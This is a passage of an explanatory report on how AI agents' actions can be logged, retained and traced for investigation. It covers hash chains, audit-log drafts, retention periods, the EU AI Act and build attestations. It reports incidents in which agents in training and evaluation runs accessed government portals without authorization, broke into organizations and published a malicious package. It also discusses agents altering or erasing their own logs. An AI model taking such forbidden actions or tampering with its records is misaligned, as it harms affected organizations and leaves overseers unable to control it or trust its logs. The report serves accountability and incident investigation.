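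This does not help on Monday morning, because the scheduler starts the refund script in its own environment, which never contained the agent's trace identifier. If the script has tracing, it begins a new trace, and otherwise it leaves none. OpenObserve lists background jobs among the places where propagation breaks. Later runs of the job could have recorded the identifier if the agent or the harness had written it into the scheduler entry at step 38. But it has to be saved when the job is created, and nobody asked the agent to do that.

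Newer software can at least trace the script without the agent's cooperation. An entry in OpenTelemetry's *Posts in 2026* (2026) announces version 1.0.0 of a tool that traces running Linux programs without changes to their source code. Such a tool might record the script's requests to the refund system and the chat service, but it could not identify which agent wrote the script.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

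Tracing formats are mainly for debugging, and several people have proposed separate formats for audits. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log in which each event is one record with 12 mandatory fields. Some fields identify the record, the agent and its version, and the session. Others give the time, the kind of action, its details and outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The rest link the record to the previous one and state how well the agent's identity has been verified. The log has separate formats for the details of tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to another agent, escalations to a human, errors and changes in the agent's state.

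Sharif's records contain hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs. A hash is a short value that a formula calculates from a text. Anyone with the same text can recalculate the hash and compare, but nobody can turn the hash back into the text. For step 26, an investigator could use the log to confirm that a surviving script matches what the agent wrote, but only if they can rebuild the exact parameters of the call. They couldn't use it to recover a lost script. Companies that want the raw data must keep it in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier.

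*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the collection of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The first version dates from March 2026 and the second from August. Sharif, the author, gives its intended status as "Standards Track" in the header, but the IETF's tracker listed the first version as an individual draft with no stream, meaning it had not entered any route to publication. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most (this one in February 2027) and carry a standard warning to cite them only as work in progress.

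Sharif presents the format as a way to meet the logging rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and still gives August 2026 as the starting date. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies therefore have more time to comply, and it is unclear whether they will settle on this format. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, and Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, have submitted their own drafts. Like Sharif's format, neither was an adopted standard.

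### What one adequate record contains

Neither OpenTelemetry's conventions nor Sharif's draft covers everything an investigator would want to know about step 33. The table shows a record that would be adequate for the refund case, with invented values.

| Content | Example for step 33 | OpenTelemetry's generative-AI fields | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, call and trace | Run 118, call 33, trace 4bf9… | Yes | Run and record only |
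| Start and duration | 14:02:11, 420 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| Agent, its version, model | Office agent 2.1, model name | Yes | Yes |
| Tool and server | create_webhook, chat server | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | Finance channel, name of the webhook | Opt-in | Hash only |
| Result | Webhook 5521 created | Opt-in | Hash only |
| Credential | Employee's token, by fingerprint | No | Type of credential only |
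| Who gave the task | Finance manager, with the instruction | No | No |
| Permission check | Allowed under policy version 3 | No | Yes |
| Which component wrote the record | MCP gateway | No | Yes |
| Link to the previous record | Hash of record 32 | No | Yes |

The number 5521 in the result is the chat service's ID for the webhook, so an investigator who finds it in that service's audit log can go straight to this record without matching times. The credential's fingerprint similarly lets an investigator recognize the token without copying the secret into another file.

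An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's reasoning, should make and record permission decisions. The record should include the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. I would add the original instruction, because a policy check can show that the tool was allowed without showing that anyone wanted a webhook.

### How a hash chain works

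A log is tamper-evident if readers can detect later changes to it. The usual method is a hash chain. It uses a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The smallest change to the text gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If rᵢ is record number i, its hash is

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where ‖ means joining the two texts end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Every hash thus depends on its own record and on all the records before it. In Sharif's version each record contains the hash of the previous one, which has the same effect. Before hashing, the software also puts each record into a standard form, since two programs might otherwise write the same fields in a different order and get different hashes.

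Suppose the refund log has one record for each of the 40 steps, and somebody later edits record 26 to make the script look harmless. Recalculating the hash of record 26 then gives a value that differs from the stored h₂₆. If the editor replaces h₂₆ too, the mismatch moves to record 27, because the stored h₂₇ depends on the old h₂₆. To remove every mismatch, the editor must recalculate all 15 hashes from h₂₆ to h₄₀. That takes less than two milliseconds by Sharif's figures of about 0.1 milliseconds to standardize a record and 0.01 to hash it.

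A hash chain on its own therefore protects only against someone who can change just part of the log. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can compute a new, valid chain. That chain will end in a different h₄₀, so comparing it with the original h₄₀ reveals the change, provided the original was saved where the editor can't reach it.

Deleting records from the end is even easier. If someone deletes records 38 to 40, the log no longer shows that the agent scheduled a job, but the hashes in records 1 to 37 still match. A reader can detect the deletion only by comparing the log with a saved copy of the latest hash or the record count.

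Sharif's draft has a closing record with the number of records and a hash of the entire session, and it recommends storing that hash in a separate system that allows only additions. If the closing record is missing, monitoring software should mark the session as "orphaned" and add a substitute that lists a crash as the cause. A crash and a deliberate deletion would then look the same, unless the separate system had received hashes during the run. How much someone could delete unnoticed depends on how often those hashes were sent.

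Digital signatures make rewriting harder. The recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who changes record 26 without the private key can recalculate the hashes but can't produce 15 valid signatures. The signatures also help identify the writer. But they don't reveal that records were deleted from the end of the log, because records 1 to 37 keep their valid signatures. And if the key is on the agent's machine, where the agent could use it, a valid signature is weak evidence of who wrote the record.

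Under European privacy law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, but erasing a record would break the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps its hash, so that the checking software accepts the gap. The log still shows that a record existed and when, but not what was in it, and a reader has to trust the stated reason for the deletion.

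### What an intact chain proves

An intact hash chain, with its last hash stored safely elsewhere, shows that nobody has changed the records since that hash was saved. It doesn't show that the records were true when they were written, so such logs are not proof of what an agent did, although people who sell or propose them sometimes say they are.

An example in Sharif's own draft, a log of a payment agent, shows the problem. Its second record describes a call to a sanctions-checking service and is labelled "pre_execution", which means the recorder wrote it before the call. But the record also contains the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. This is probably a slip in an invented example. The draft forbids false labels, but it requires software to check only some labels, mainly those on refused and escalated actions. A program could hash and sign this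 record, and every test of the chain would still succeed.

Sharif added the label to fix a weakness in the first version, which was that a log written after an action can't prove that anything checked the action beforehand. Under the August version, high-risk systems should therefore write a record before and after every action that changes something in an outside system. The first record is useful even without a dispute over permissions, because if the machine crashes between the two, the log still shows what the agent was about to do. A trusted outside timestamp can establish that the first record existed by a certain time. To show that this was before the action, an investigator also needs the time of the action from another source, such as the chat service's log.

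A chain can also be incomplete, because it has no links for events that nobody recorded. If the refund script sends a test message during the run, the log may contain only the command that started the script. If the agent creates a second webhook through a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the chain shows no gap. Infosecurity Magazine similarly notes that adopting a standard doesn't prove that the relevant actions were captured. A missing entry is also ambiguous. According to the post on missing telemetry listed in OpenTelemetry's blog index, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. An entry may also be missing because the tracing system kept only a sample of traces to save space.

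The best way to check a record is to compare it with one from a system with a different owner. If the transcript and the chat service's log both show webhook 5521 at 14:02, a mistake or forgery would have to affect both systems. If the chat service lists two new webhooks and the transcript mentions only one, either the transcript is incomplete or the employee created the other. Agreement between the transcript and the provider's log is weaker evidence of a tool's result, because both rely on what the harness reported.

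Few research systems offer even the limited protection of a hash chain. Wang and colleagues call protection against modification "trace assurance", and few of the works they surveyed reported tamper-evident or attested traces. Their survey covers only a selection of works, so commercial products may do better.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent with a command line can usually change any file that its user account can change. If the harness runs under the same account, that may include the transcript and the key that signs it. The agent might erase the log without intending to hide anything, for example by deleting old files to free disk space or restoring a folder to an earlier state. If an investigator can't rule this out, a gap in the log is hard to interpret.

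Sharif allows an agent to write its own records only at the two lowest levels of identity verification, and asks it to declare at the start of the session that it is doing so. At higher levels, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key. Hood's draft makes this separation a basic principle. The log's operator signs each statement, so an agent can't forge a record about itself. Sharif also suggests keeping two copies of the log, one for everyday searches and one that accepts only new entries. Someone other than the agent's operator should run the second copy, and regular comparisons would show any differences between the two.

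These measures don't make the recorder neutral. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is true of the software, but not necessarily of the company behind it. If the refund leak leads to a lawsuit, the company that ran the agent has an interest in what the log shows. This is the best reason to give an outside party the second copy, or at least the saved hashes.

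Logs that are more independent of the agent also tend to record less of its work. In the refund case, the MCP server is well separated from the agent but records only step 33, while the harness records all six steps but is much closer to the agent. It is sensible to use both kinds of log. The harness sends each entry to another machine as soon as the entry is written, using an account that can add entries but not change them, and the gateway and the operating system keep their own logs. The agent might still interfere with the harness's entries before they are sent, but not afterwards.

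### What logging costs

The cryptography takes little time. Sharif gives about 2 milliseconds for a signed record, nearly all of it for the signature, and 50 to 200 milliseconds for a timestamp from an outside authority. These are Sharif's own figures for ordinary hardware, and the paper does not describe the test. If the refund run's log had a separate record for each call and response, plus an opening and a closing record, it would contain 82 records and take about 0.16 seconds to write at that rate. Outside timestamps for every record would add 4 to 16 seconds, so Sharif recommends requesting them in batches.

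Such records also take little storage. Sharif estimates up to 2,000 bytes per record with the optional fields, or about 164 kilobytes for the refund run. An agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. For system-level auditing, BEEP's small slowdown suggests that finer records need not slow programs much either, although Lee and colleagues tested ordinary programs in 2013, not agents.

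Logging full content takes much more storage, and the amount grows faster than the length of the run. If the harness sends the whole history with every model call and the log saves each input in full, the log stores the first step's text again with every later call. If each of the 40 steps adds the same amount of text, the inputs contain 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 portions of text, compared with 40 if the log stored each portion once. Large logs are also harder to use. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search.

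A log can avoid most of the repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing, for every model call, which pieces the input contained. For step 26, the list would show whether the forum page and any early instructions were still in the context.

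## Do the records still exist when an incident is found?

The records are often gone by the time an incident is found. In several of the best-documented incidents of 2026, nobody noticed what an AI agent had done for roughly two to four months. The companies that serve models commonly delete a customer's prompts and outputs after 30 days, or never store them. Investigators could still reconstruct those incidents because the agents were running in the AI companies' own tests, and the companies had kept the records. A business that uses an agent for office work may have no such records.

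Suppose D is the number of days from an action to its discovery, H the number of further days before someone stops the automatic deletion, and R the number of days a log is kept. A record survives if

D + H < R.

A company can look up R in its settings or its contracts. It learns D only after an incident.

### How long agents' actions went unnoticed

| Incident | Date of action | Date of discovery | Who noticed | From which record |
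|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18, 2026 | August 11 or 12 | OpenAI | Stored training and evaluation runs |
| A New South Wales government website | June 2026 | September 29 | OpenAI | The same archive |
| Three organizations that Claude models broke into | April 2026 onwards | July 24 | Anthropic | Stored evaluation transcripts |
| A German programming wiki | About two months, including June 2026 | Deletions from June, report by September 7 | Moderators, then outside researchers | The wiki's public edits |
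| A test at the UK AI Security Institute | During the test | During the test, contained within an hour | The institute's monitoring | Network traffic |

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation in June. In the Medicare case, an experimental model was supposed to use published statistics to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions, but it opened non-public files behind the portal instead. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on August 11. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by August 12.

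OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, 84 days after the act. OpenAI had taken about 54 days to notice the act and another 30 to tell the agency. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

Services Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The 30 days of silence threatened the agency's evidence as much as the 54 days before them, because its own logs were ageing throughout. When its staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, the intrusion was 88 days old by Australian dates, so a server log with a 90-day limit would have had two days left.

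OpenAI's account of the evidence also changed. The September email, which Information Age quotes, said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The later statement, as given in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Both statements say the model did not access individual patient records. "No evidence" in a first report can mean that the reviewers haven't finished looking, so it matters how much of the archive they had searched by then.

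The New South Wales case took longer to find, although it also dates from June and OpenAI was already searching. Agents had accessed historical non-public data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that OpenAI found the case on September 29 and informed the state after a 48-hour review. By September 29, at least 91 days had passed since the access, so if the state kept logs for 90 days, the relevant entries would already have been gone. The Guardian attributed the gap between the two disclosures to the amount of data OpenAI had to review.

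*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that Anthropic found by rereading old transcripts. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23 and identified all three incidents the next day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27. By the time it published the report, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. The earliest incidents date to April, so they went unnoticed for at least 85 days.

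Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A company that saved storage by keeping a random 1% of its traces would have had about a 6% chance of keeping even one of the six. Anthropic could also describe what the models had concluded about their surroundings, because the transcripts included reasoning text, which a list of tool calls would have lacked.

An artifact and the agent behind it can be discovered at very different times. In one of the incidents, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic did not learn from the removal which run had made the package, and identified that run only in July.

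The wiki is a similar case. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to independent researchers, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant site over about two months. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Moderators began deleting pages in June. Although the evidence was public and the unusual activity was visible, the published report came about three months after the deletions began.

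The exception is the UK AI Security Institute's incident from the previous section, which the team reportedly contained within an hour. Even a log kept for one day would be enough in that case. But the institute was watching its experiment as it ran, and few companies watch their office agents that way.

Missing records did not cause the long delays in the other cases. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted both companies' reviews. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, and an article in Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If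 the break-in had happened in October, Anthropic might have been looking for April's incidents six months after they happened.

### How long the records last

Customers can't rely on a model provider's logs for long. For its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. For years, OpenAI's standard API terms have allowed it to keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Either company can keep a record longer, but only if someone tells it that the record matters before it is deleted.

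Many business customers have arranged for the provider to store nothing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child abuse material, which the law obliges it to report. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, zero retention is unavailable for its most capable models unless the company expressly authorizes it. Anthropic relaxed its retention requirement after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. One way to get an exception is through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a program in which customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

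In the refund case, zero retention leaves the harness transcript as the only log with the script's text, so an investigator has to look for it there.

It isn't always obvious which retention arrangement covered a particular run. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an organization with zero retention can switch on 30-day storage for a single workspace, so two agents in the same company may leave different records. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers some models in its Bedrock service only to customers who agree that it may retain their data and share it with the model's developer, so two companies may hold a copy. Zero retention at the provider does not cover data processed by third-party websites and integrations, according to Anthropic's retention page, so the vendor of an MCP server might still have the request that created a webhook.

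CX Today advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts. An investigator has reason to ask the same question, because even a list of request times could show that an agent was active when a webhook appeared.

Cloud logs tend to last longer than prompts, but they contain less. Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records administrative actions in a customer's cloud account, shows the past 90 days of events by default. Customers can store events for longer if they set this up beforehand. Google Cloud keeps its log of administrative changes for 400 days. It keeps its log of who read which data for 30 days by default, but for most services a customer has to switch that log on first. Firewalls have no common default. Many store entries on their own disk and overwrite the oldest when the disk is full, so a busy week can shorten how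 long entries last.

The table compares these periods with two of the delays. It assumes that nobody stopped the deletion early or paid for longer storage.

| Record | Default period | Still there after 45 days? | Still there after 84 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs under zero retention | None | No | No |
| Prompts and outputs at Anthropic (Fable and Mythos models) | 30 days | No | No |
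| Google Cloud, reading of data | 30 days, if switched on | No | No |
| Amazon CloudTrail, administrative actions | 90 days | Yes | Yes, for six more days |
| Google Cloud, administrative changes | 400 days | Yes | Yes |
| Firewall | Depends on disk space and settings | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Records containing the agent's inputs and the text it wrote are kept for the shortest time. After three months, an investigator may be able to show that an account created something, but not what the agent had read or been told.

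### The refund example after 45 days

Suppose the company in the refund example deletes its harness transcripts after 30 days, and its model provider does the same. If someone finds the customer data after 45 days, both records will already have been gone for 15 days.

Much of the integration itself survives. The script is still on the disk, the scheduler entry still starts it, and the package is still installed. The webhook still exists in the chat service, and the service's audit log may still record its creation. The messages are in the channel unless somebody has deleted them. The investigator can therefore work out what the job does today and switch it off.

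Other facts went with the transcript:

- the list of 40 steps, and with it the simplest proof that one run made the script, the webhook and the schedule
- the forum page as the agent saw it (the page may still be online, but its author could have changed it)
- earlier versions of the script and the output of any test
- any instruction to leave out customer names, if somebody gave one in the session
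- anything the agent wrote about its choice of channel

The finance manager may remember giving the instruction. Without a record of it, the investigator has to rely on that memory, and the agent has no memory of the instruction to compare it with.

Even where logs survive, a rolling limit removes the record of how a lasting integration was created, while the integration keeps adding records of its effects. If the operating system's log also goes back 30 days, then on day 45 it covers days 15 to 45. It contains four or five Monday jobs that look alike, but not the creation of the scheduler entry. An investigator could easily conclude from this log that the job had always been there.

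The first two Monday posts are outside that window too. If the chat service's access log has the same limit, the company can't tell which contractors opened those posts and may have to assume all of them did.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal minimum for AI logs, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify when a system presents a risk, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both duties cover only the logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, particularly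 on data protection, can change the period.

Keeping logs for six months would have covered every delay in the table of incidents, but an integration can run for a year before anyone discovers it. A log can also satisfy Article 12 and still be of limited use for reconstructing a workflow, because the Act doesn't require it to contain the full context or the text of scripts. The Act lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification.

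Because of the postponement, the duties will not apply until December 2, 2027, for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

Even then, many agents will remain outside them. The sensitive uses include hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Posting refund reports is not one of them, but the same software could be covered if the company used it to rank job applicants. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which fits self-composed workflows badly. An agent provided as a general assistant might build a filter for job applications on its own, in a company that never considered it a high-risk system and has not set up its logs accordingly.

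The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The agents in the Medicare and Anthropic incidents were running in internal tests. It is debatable whether the exemption still holds once such an agent has reached a real government portal, so the six-month rule may not have protected those transcripts.

### Reporting deadlines and the time for reconstruction

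Some laws also limit how long a company can investigate before it has to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours to report a safety incident.

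These deadlines start when an incident is discovered or when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred, so they limit the delay in reporting but not the months in which nobody notices. OpenAI took 30 days after discovery to email Services Australia, twice the Californian limit and ten times New York's, though neither law would necessarily have applied. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to the state, not to the organization whose system the agent entered. The company in the refund example isn't a frontier developer, so its deadlines would come from ordinary privacy law, such as the European data protection rules that give a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator.

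Anthropic's review suggests that a first report within 72 hours is possible but tight. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organizations the following Monday, which was much easier because it had complete transcripts in one place. Investigators who have to collect logs from a chat service, a cloud company and a vendor's sandbox could spend all 72 hours waiting for replies.

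A company with three days to report an incident should first stop records from being deleted, then report what it knows, and do most of the analysis later. Anthropic presented its published account as its current understanding and said it would update it. An early report like this is useful if the company states which records it has searched and which it has not. OpenAI changed its account of the credentials after a month of internal review, so a longer deadline does not guarantee a correct first report.

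Article 73 of the AI Act protects the evidence more directly for high-risk systems. When providers investigate a serious incident, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until they have informed the authorities. For an agent, changing the standing instructions or the model version might count as such an alteration. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for the most serious cases.

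### The case against keeping everything

Companies have good reasons to delete transcripts. A transcript records what employees typed and whatever the agent read, which in the refund example may include the records of customers who never dealt with an AI system. If the agent fetched full records during a test, the transcript would be a second copy of the data that leaked. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and the possibility of a future investigation is a weak justification for keeping all of it indefinitely.

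Logs can also expose secrets. The API key from step 14 entered the context as plain text. If the log stores the full input of every model call, the key could appear in the inputs for steps 15 to 40, which makes 26 more copies. Anyone who can read the log can then use the refund system. Someone who steals a company's transcripts may get both its keys and a description of what each key gives access to.

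Businesses also worry about what their suppliers can see. OpenAI names financial records, health data, confidential plans and proprietary research as material its customers need to protect, and says mandatory retention conflicts with many organizations' security obligations. OpenAI had a commercial reason to stress this, because its post promoted its own zero-retention offer at a time when Anthropic required storage for its best models. But CX Today's account of the objections to Anthropic's rule indicates that the concern is real.

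Cost is a serious objection at the scale of an AI laboratory. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records and spending more than $500,000 a day on the work, even though AI does much of the sifting. Most of that money probably doesn't go to storage, since at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 50 petabytes would cost $1 million a month, about as much as two days of the review. The review has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organizations.

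An ordinary company would pay far less. If each of the 40 refund steps adds 10 kilobytes of text and the log stores each piece once, the run produces 400 kilobytes of logs. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would collect 146 gigabytes in a year, which would cost about $3 a month to store at the same assumed price. For most users of agents, then, privacy and secrecy are better reasons to delete the logs than cost.

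### Ways to keep less and still investigate

Redaction removes sensitive text before the log is stored. It works well for credentials, which software can replace with fingerprints, but less well for personal data. If the software replaces every customer's name with a blank, the transcript no longer shows whether a test message named real people or invented ones, which the refund investigator needs to know. Consistent placeholders, such as "customer 17", preserve more information. Automatic redaction also misses some sensitive text, so a redacted log still needs protection.

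Hashed references, as in Sharif's draft, go further and keep none of the text. But short or predictable values can still be recovered from their hashes. For example, a computer can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

Tiered retention means keeping different parts of the log for different periods. A company might keep identifiers, times and hashes for several years and the full text for 30 days. In the refund case, the investigator on day 45 could still link the webhook, the script and the schedule to one run, but would know nothing about the forum page.

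How long a company keeps a transcript could also depend on what the run left behind. If a run created a webhook, a credential or a scheduled job, the company could keep the full transcript until six months after that thing is removed. Transcripts of the many runs that leave nothing lasting could expire after 30 days. This would have saved the refund transcript. But the harness or gateway would have to recognize that step 38 created something lasting, and it might miss a webhook that a script sets up partway through. The company could catch some of these by regularly checking each system's lists of webhooks and scheduled jobs for any it had missed, if it did so within the 30 days.

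Sealed access keeps the content but restricts who can read it. The company encrypts the transcripts and, for example, requires both a security officer and a privacy officer to approve opening one. OpenAI is testing a version of this between itself and its customers, called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of an alert. Customers investigate alerts using the information in their own systems and can choose to share some of it.

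This meets most of the privacy objections while preserving the records, but only the customer can open them. If the refund company loses its key, or deletes the transcripts after learning of the leak, OpenAI has nothing readable to give an outside investigator. The problem is worse for an organization in Services Australia's position, whose evidence would be in the sealed records of a company it has never dealt with. It would need to find out that those records exist, then persuade or compel the company to open them.

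## How can what an agent leaves behind be traced to a run and a person?

On day 45, the transcript is gone, so the refund investigator has to start from the remaining artifacts. Each comes with a little information about its origin.

| Artifact | What an investigator can look up | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The file's owner and the date of its last change | Who or what wrote the text |
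| Scheduled job | The account it runs under | What created the entry |
| Package | Its name, version and publisher | Why the agent chose it |
| API key | Perhaps who issued it, and when | Who uses it now |
| Webhook | The account that created it, and when | Whether the employee or a program acted |

None of these details identifies run 118 or the finance manager who gave the instruction. A company can trace files with records that tie their content to a run, but to trace credentials and jobs it has to change how agents sign in.

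### Version control and AI authorship labels

Git, the most widely used version control system, would help if the agent had put the script in a shared repository. Its "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line. But Git takes the author's name from a setting on the machine, so a commit an agent makes on an employee's laptop normally has the employee's name on it.

Some coding agents add a line to the commit message that lists the agent as a co-author. The line is fair evidence that an agent took part, but its absence is only weak evidence that none did, because anyone can delete the line or switch it off. The line covers the whole commit, which may mix the agent's work with a person's.

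Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposal from the company behind a code editor, would attribute individual lines instead. An Agent Trace record lists ranges of lines in a file and marks each as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model's name, a link to the conversation and a hash of the lines. To trace a suspicious line, an investigator uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026), a software vendor's explanation of the format, describes a case where line-level attribution would matter. A single commit under one developer's name contains 200 lines that she wrote, 150 that Claude generated and 50 that she edited afterwards.

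However, the format requires little. The shortest valid record in the specification contains a file path and a range marked "ai", but no model, conversation or commit. The format has no field for the person who gave the task. Cursor released the specification in January 2026 as a request for comments, and it still contains inconsistencies. For example, the schema accepts only two-part version numbers, so the specification's own sample records, labelled 0.1.0, would fail a strict check.

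Cursor also leaves storage to whoever implements the format. One such tool, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps its records in the developer's home directory until someone shares them, so they could be lost with the computer. A similar tool, *agentdiff*, writes signed records to the repository, with an excerpt of the prompt. Cursor doesn't specify what should happen when developers rewrite a project's history, which gives the commits new identifiers. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. *Agent Trace* (2026), an April assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest.

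The refund script sits on a disk outside any repository, so blame can't trace it, although a stored hash of its lines could still match. A webhook or scheduler entry in another system is even further from what the format was designed for. In *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer asked where artifacts other than code belong. The developer planned to keep each run's inputs and outputs in a separate record and use Agent Trace only for the code.

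### An attestation for the refund script

An attestation can cover any file, whether or not it is in a repository. in-toto is an open format for these signed statements, and SLSA, a set of specifications for secure software builds, defines what a statement about a build should contain. An attestation for the refund script might look like the one below. Its values are invented, and it shortens several identifiers that are web addresses in the real format.

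```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "post_refunds.py", "digest": { "sha256": "9c1e..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "office agent run",
      "externalParameters": {
        "instruction": "Post last week's refunds to the finance channel every Monday"
      },
      "internalParameters": { "model": "model name" },
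      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "forum page", "digest": { "sha256": "41d7..." } },
        { "name": "settings file", "digest": { "sha256": "b306..." } },
        { "name": "package", "digest": { "sha256": "e80b..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "company agent harness" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-118",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-01T13:47:05Z",
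        "finishedOn": "2026-09-01T14:04:38Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "transcript", "digest": { "sha256": "5fa2..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The "subject" is the script, identified by its hash. The "buildDefinition" lists what went into it, and "runDetails" identifies the software that produced it and the run. On day 45, the investigator would hash the script on the disk, search the company's attestations for the same value and find run 118. The statement is small and contains no customer data, so the company could keep it for years after deleting the transcript. The search would fail if somebody had since corrected even a typo in the script, because the hash would be different.

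SLSA has no standard field for the person who asked for a build, but it allows extra fields, so the harness could add the finance manager's name.

Even for ordinary software, someone has to assemble such a statement from several places. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide to the build tool Bazel, explains that the build tool, the file store and the system that launches builds each supply only part of it. For an agent, the harness has the run number, but the hashes of files that a script wrote may have to come from the sandbox.

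### When the agent improvises the build

SLSA treats a build as a fixed template that somebody fills in with parameters. The "buildType" should lead to a readable description of the template, with instructions for starting the same build again. A recipient can then compare the parameters with what they expect of a good build. In the refund run, the only template is the agent's loop, so the recipient has no more specific expectations to check the run against. Two runs with the same instruction would both fit that template, even if one produced a script that posts totals and the other a script that posts full customer records.

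SLSA's Build Level 3 also requires the external parameters to be complete, so that no outside party has another way to influence the build. An agent that reads web pages during the run can't meet this requirement. The forum page was not one of the parameters, but its author may have shaped the script.

Attestations could still be useful for improvised work if the harness recorded more. It would have to hash each page, file and package when the agent reads it, because the forum page may change the next day. It would also have to issue a statement whenever the agent creates something lasting. SLSA counts everything fetched during a build as a dependency, so the script's dependency list would include every page the agent had opened by step 26, whether or not the page affected the script. The list would therefore support PROV's "used" relation but not "wasDerivedFrom". It may also have gaps,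 since SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness.

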